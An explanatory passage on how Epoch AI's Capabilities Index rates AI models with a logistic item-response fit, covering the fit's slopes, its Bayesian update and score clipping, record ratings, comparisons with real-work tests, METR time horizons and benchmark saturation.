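| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
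| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |
| Elo points per ECI point | 14 | 36 |

An ECI point therefore does not correspond to a fixed change in odds. Its effect is more than twice as large on ARC-AGI as on WeirdML.

Suppose a new model scores 70 per cent on WeirdML and 80 per cent on ARC-AGI. Solving the equation separately for each benchmark gives a capability of 156 from WeirdML and 152 from ARC-AGI. The least-squares fit to both scores is 153. It is closer to the ARC-AGI figure because ARC-AGI has the steeper slope, so its predicted score becomes inaccurate faster as the estimate moves away from 152.

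One number per model predicts benchmark scores fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the equation explained an average of 81 per cent of the variation. The difficulty estimates are less certain for new benchmarks on which nearly every model does badly. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates these difficulties, since most of the scores lie on the flat part of the curve.

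### Perfect scores

In November 2026, Epoch AI replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which estimates a range of plausible ratings for each model (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The Bayesian fit also gives the probability that one model is more capable than another, such as 72 per cent for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Opus 5.5. Ratings for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by only about one point on average.

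The new fit can't use scores of exactly 0 or 100 per cent, so Epoch AI changes them to 0.1 and 99.9 per cent. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) points out that this choice affects the ratings. It does so because the new fit uses a score's log-odds, which in natural-log units are 4.6 at 99 per cent, 6.9 at 99.9 and 9.2 at 99.99. The old fit used differences between percentages, so 99.9 and 99.99 were practically the same. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, as does an undefeated player's record, so any finite substitute is partly arbitrary.

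Epoch AI also requires at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent before it rates a model. If a future model scored above 90 per cent on every benchmark, it would get no rating until Epoch AI added harder benchmarks.

### The record and the trend

Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous high was GPT-6 Astra's 169. GPT-6.2 Astra, released the same month, is roughly level with Fable 5.2.

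Using data collected up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the highest rating has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier kinds of model. Epoch AI's trend line reaches 168 in mid-November, with a 90 per cent prediction interval of 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 is at the top of that interval, about five months ahead of the line. This could be the start of faster progress, or Fable 5.2 could be an unusually good model. Bogaart and colleagues stress that it is one data point.

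Small changes in the index need careful interpretation because each new fit can alter old ratings. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points, three fewer than the November figure. The claim of steady progress also depends on the assumed logistic curve. Epoch AI intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but if benchmark scores did not follow that curve, some parts of the scale would be stretched relative to others.

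### Two tied models on real work

Epoch AI also tests models on its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and research planning, and grades the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent of that standard and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 percentage points more, although the two are roughly tied on the ECI. None of the six models tested met the full standard on any task.

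If these work tasks behaved like a benchmark with a slope between those of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a gap between 65 and 82 per cent would correspond to 4 to 11 ECI points. Errors in the two ratings might account for a gap of 4 points but are much less likely to account for 11, since recent leading models have 90 per cent intervals of about 3 points either way. The more natural explanation is that Fable 5.2 is better at this kind of work than its benchmark scores suggest, or that GPT-6.2 Astra is worse.

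The opposite mismatch appeared a month earlier. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for the lead with an average of 65 per cent, but the ECI gives a 99 per cent probability that Astra is the more capable. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks can mislead because they favour tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models to do well on them.

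Work, like games, takes more than one ability, so a different set of work tasks can also change the models' ranking. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a test of 206 tasks in fields from chip design to law, but rates it poorly at software engineering.

Some apparent mismatches disappear once we allow for the S-curve. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how often models completed freelance projects to a standard a client would accept. Claude Fable 5 managed 15.8 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 6.3 per cent. Fable 5 succeeded nearly twice as often as Opus 4.8, though it scores less than 5 points higher on the ECI. Near the floor of an S-curve, a small gain in ability can double a success rate. These two rates imply a slope of about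 0.15, well within the normal range for benchmarks. The ECI puts GPT-5.5 one point above Opus 4.8, the reverse of their order on the freelance test, but a one-point gap is too small to mean much.

### Ratings for a single domain

Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For the first two, it keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimates each model's capability using only that domain's benchmarks. A model needs results on at least two of those benchmarks. The general index included hardly any cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI added 34 and ran a new joint fit for that domain.

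In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra had a general rating of 166, but 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Fable 5.1 had a lower general rating, 164, but its software engineering rating was 167, meaning it did as well on the software benchmarks as a typical model with a general rating of 167 would.

Ho and colleagues had already found such differences between companies' models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which includes images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. A separate analysis of nearly the same data found that two numbers per model explained most of the variation in scores. The first was close to general capability, and the second was high for models that were good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics.

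The domain indexes can show that one model or family has moved ahead in a domain relative to others, but they can't show whether AI is improving faster in mathematics than in software. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The chance of success again follows an S-curve, this time in the logarithm of task length:

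`chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / horizon)^slope)`

This is item response theory with each task's difficulty set by how long it takes humans. Hours are easier to interpret than ECI points, and the difficulty doesn't depend on which models have attempted the task.

The two measures agree quite well. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60 per cent of the models, keeping the others to check it, and reported an R² of 0.85. GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, gave 0.75 on its own, and the median of the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. On their original scale, with time in minutes, the line is

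`time horizon = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)`

For GPT-5, this gives a horizon of about three hours. According to Epoch AI, the horizon doubled with roughly every 5 ECI points when the index launched. By that rule, Fable 5.2's score of 174 would mean a horizon of about 84 hours, or two working weeks. That is a long extrapolation, and checking it would require many tasks that take people weeks.

Without such tasks, the time horizon becomes very uncertain. Suppose the slope is 1 and the longest tasks in a test are 20 tasks that each take a person eight hours. Shorter tasks add little to the estimate, since a strong model passes nearly all of them.

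| Eight-hour tasks passed | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| 16 out of 20 | 32 hours |
| 18 out of 20 | 72 hours |
| 19 out of 20 | 152 hours |
| 20 out of 20 | No finite estimate |

One extra success can double the measured horizon. Passing all 20 tasks would be good evidence only that the horizon is above about 50 hours, because a model with a 50-hour horizon would do so about 5 per cent of the time. But if a mistake in the instructions made one of the 20 tasks impossible, no model's measured horizon could exceed 152 hours.

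### Where a fixed set of questions runs out

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. The time depends partly on the benchmark's slope. If the slope is 0.21, a model needs about 21 more ECI points to raise its score from 10 to 90 per cent. The leading models gain 14 points a year, so this takes them about a year and a half. If the slope is 0.08, the same rise should take nearly four years.

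FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was among the hardest benchmarks that Ho and colleagues examined in late 2025. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on it, 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, and 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes these results as the limit of what the tests can measure. A stronger model could gain at most two percentage points on any of them.

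Scores can also bunch together because models have trained on similar material. Mercor, a company that builds tests for AI developers, compared results on OpenAI's GDPval, a public set of work tasks, with results on its own extended version:

| Model | Original test | Extended test |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
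| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

Fable 5 went from last to first, and the other four models, which had been within 1.5 points of one another, were spread over 5.1 points. The extended test may be harder or contain different work, but the results would also look much like this if developers had tuned their models to the public tasks. In that case, an index built from public benchmarks would contain the same error.

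Fixed questions still have large advantages over opponents. A new model can take a test once, by itself, and its score can be compared with those of models that took the same test years ago. Ho and colleagues needed only 1,324 benchmark scores to rate 179 models, whereas Game Arena used more than 100 times as many games to rate 39. Questions with an answer key also avoid the noise of human votes. And a test score shows how close a model is to the ceiling, which an Elo rating of 1527 does not.

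Test questions, unlike opponents, don't improve, so a benchmark can't measure ability beyond its hardest question with a reliable answer unless someone adds harder ones. Epoch AI points out that the ECI, like Elo, has no maximum, because harder benchmarks can always extend the scale. But someone has to write those benchmarks and be able to tell when an answer is right. This is easiest for tasks like programming and formal proof, where a computer can check a solution that no person could have found.
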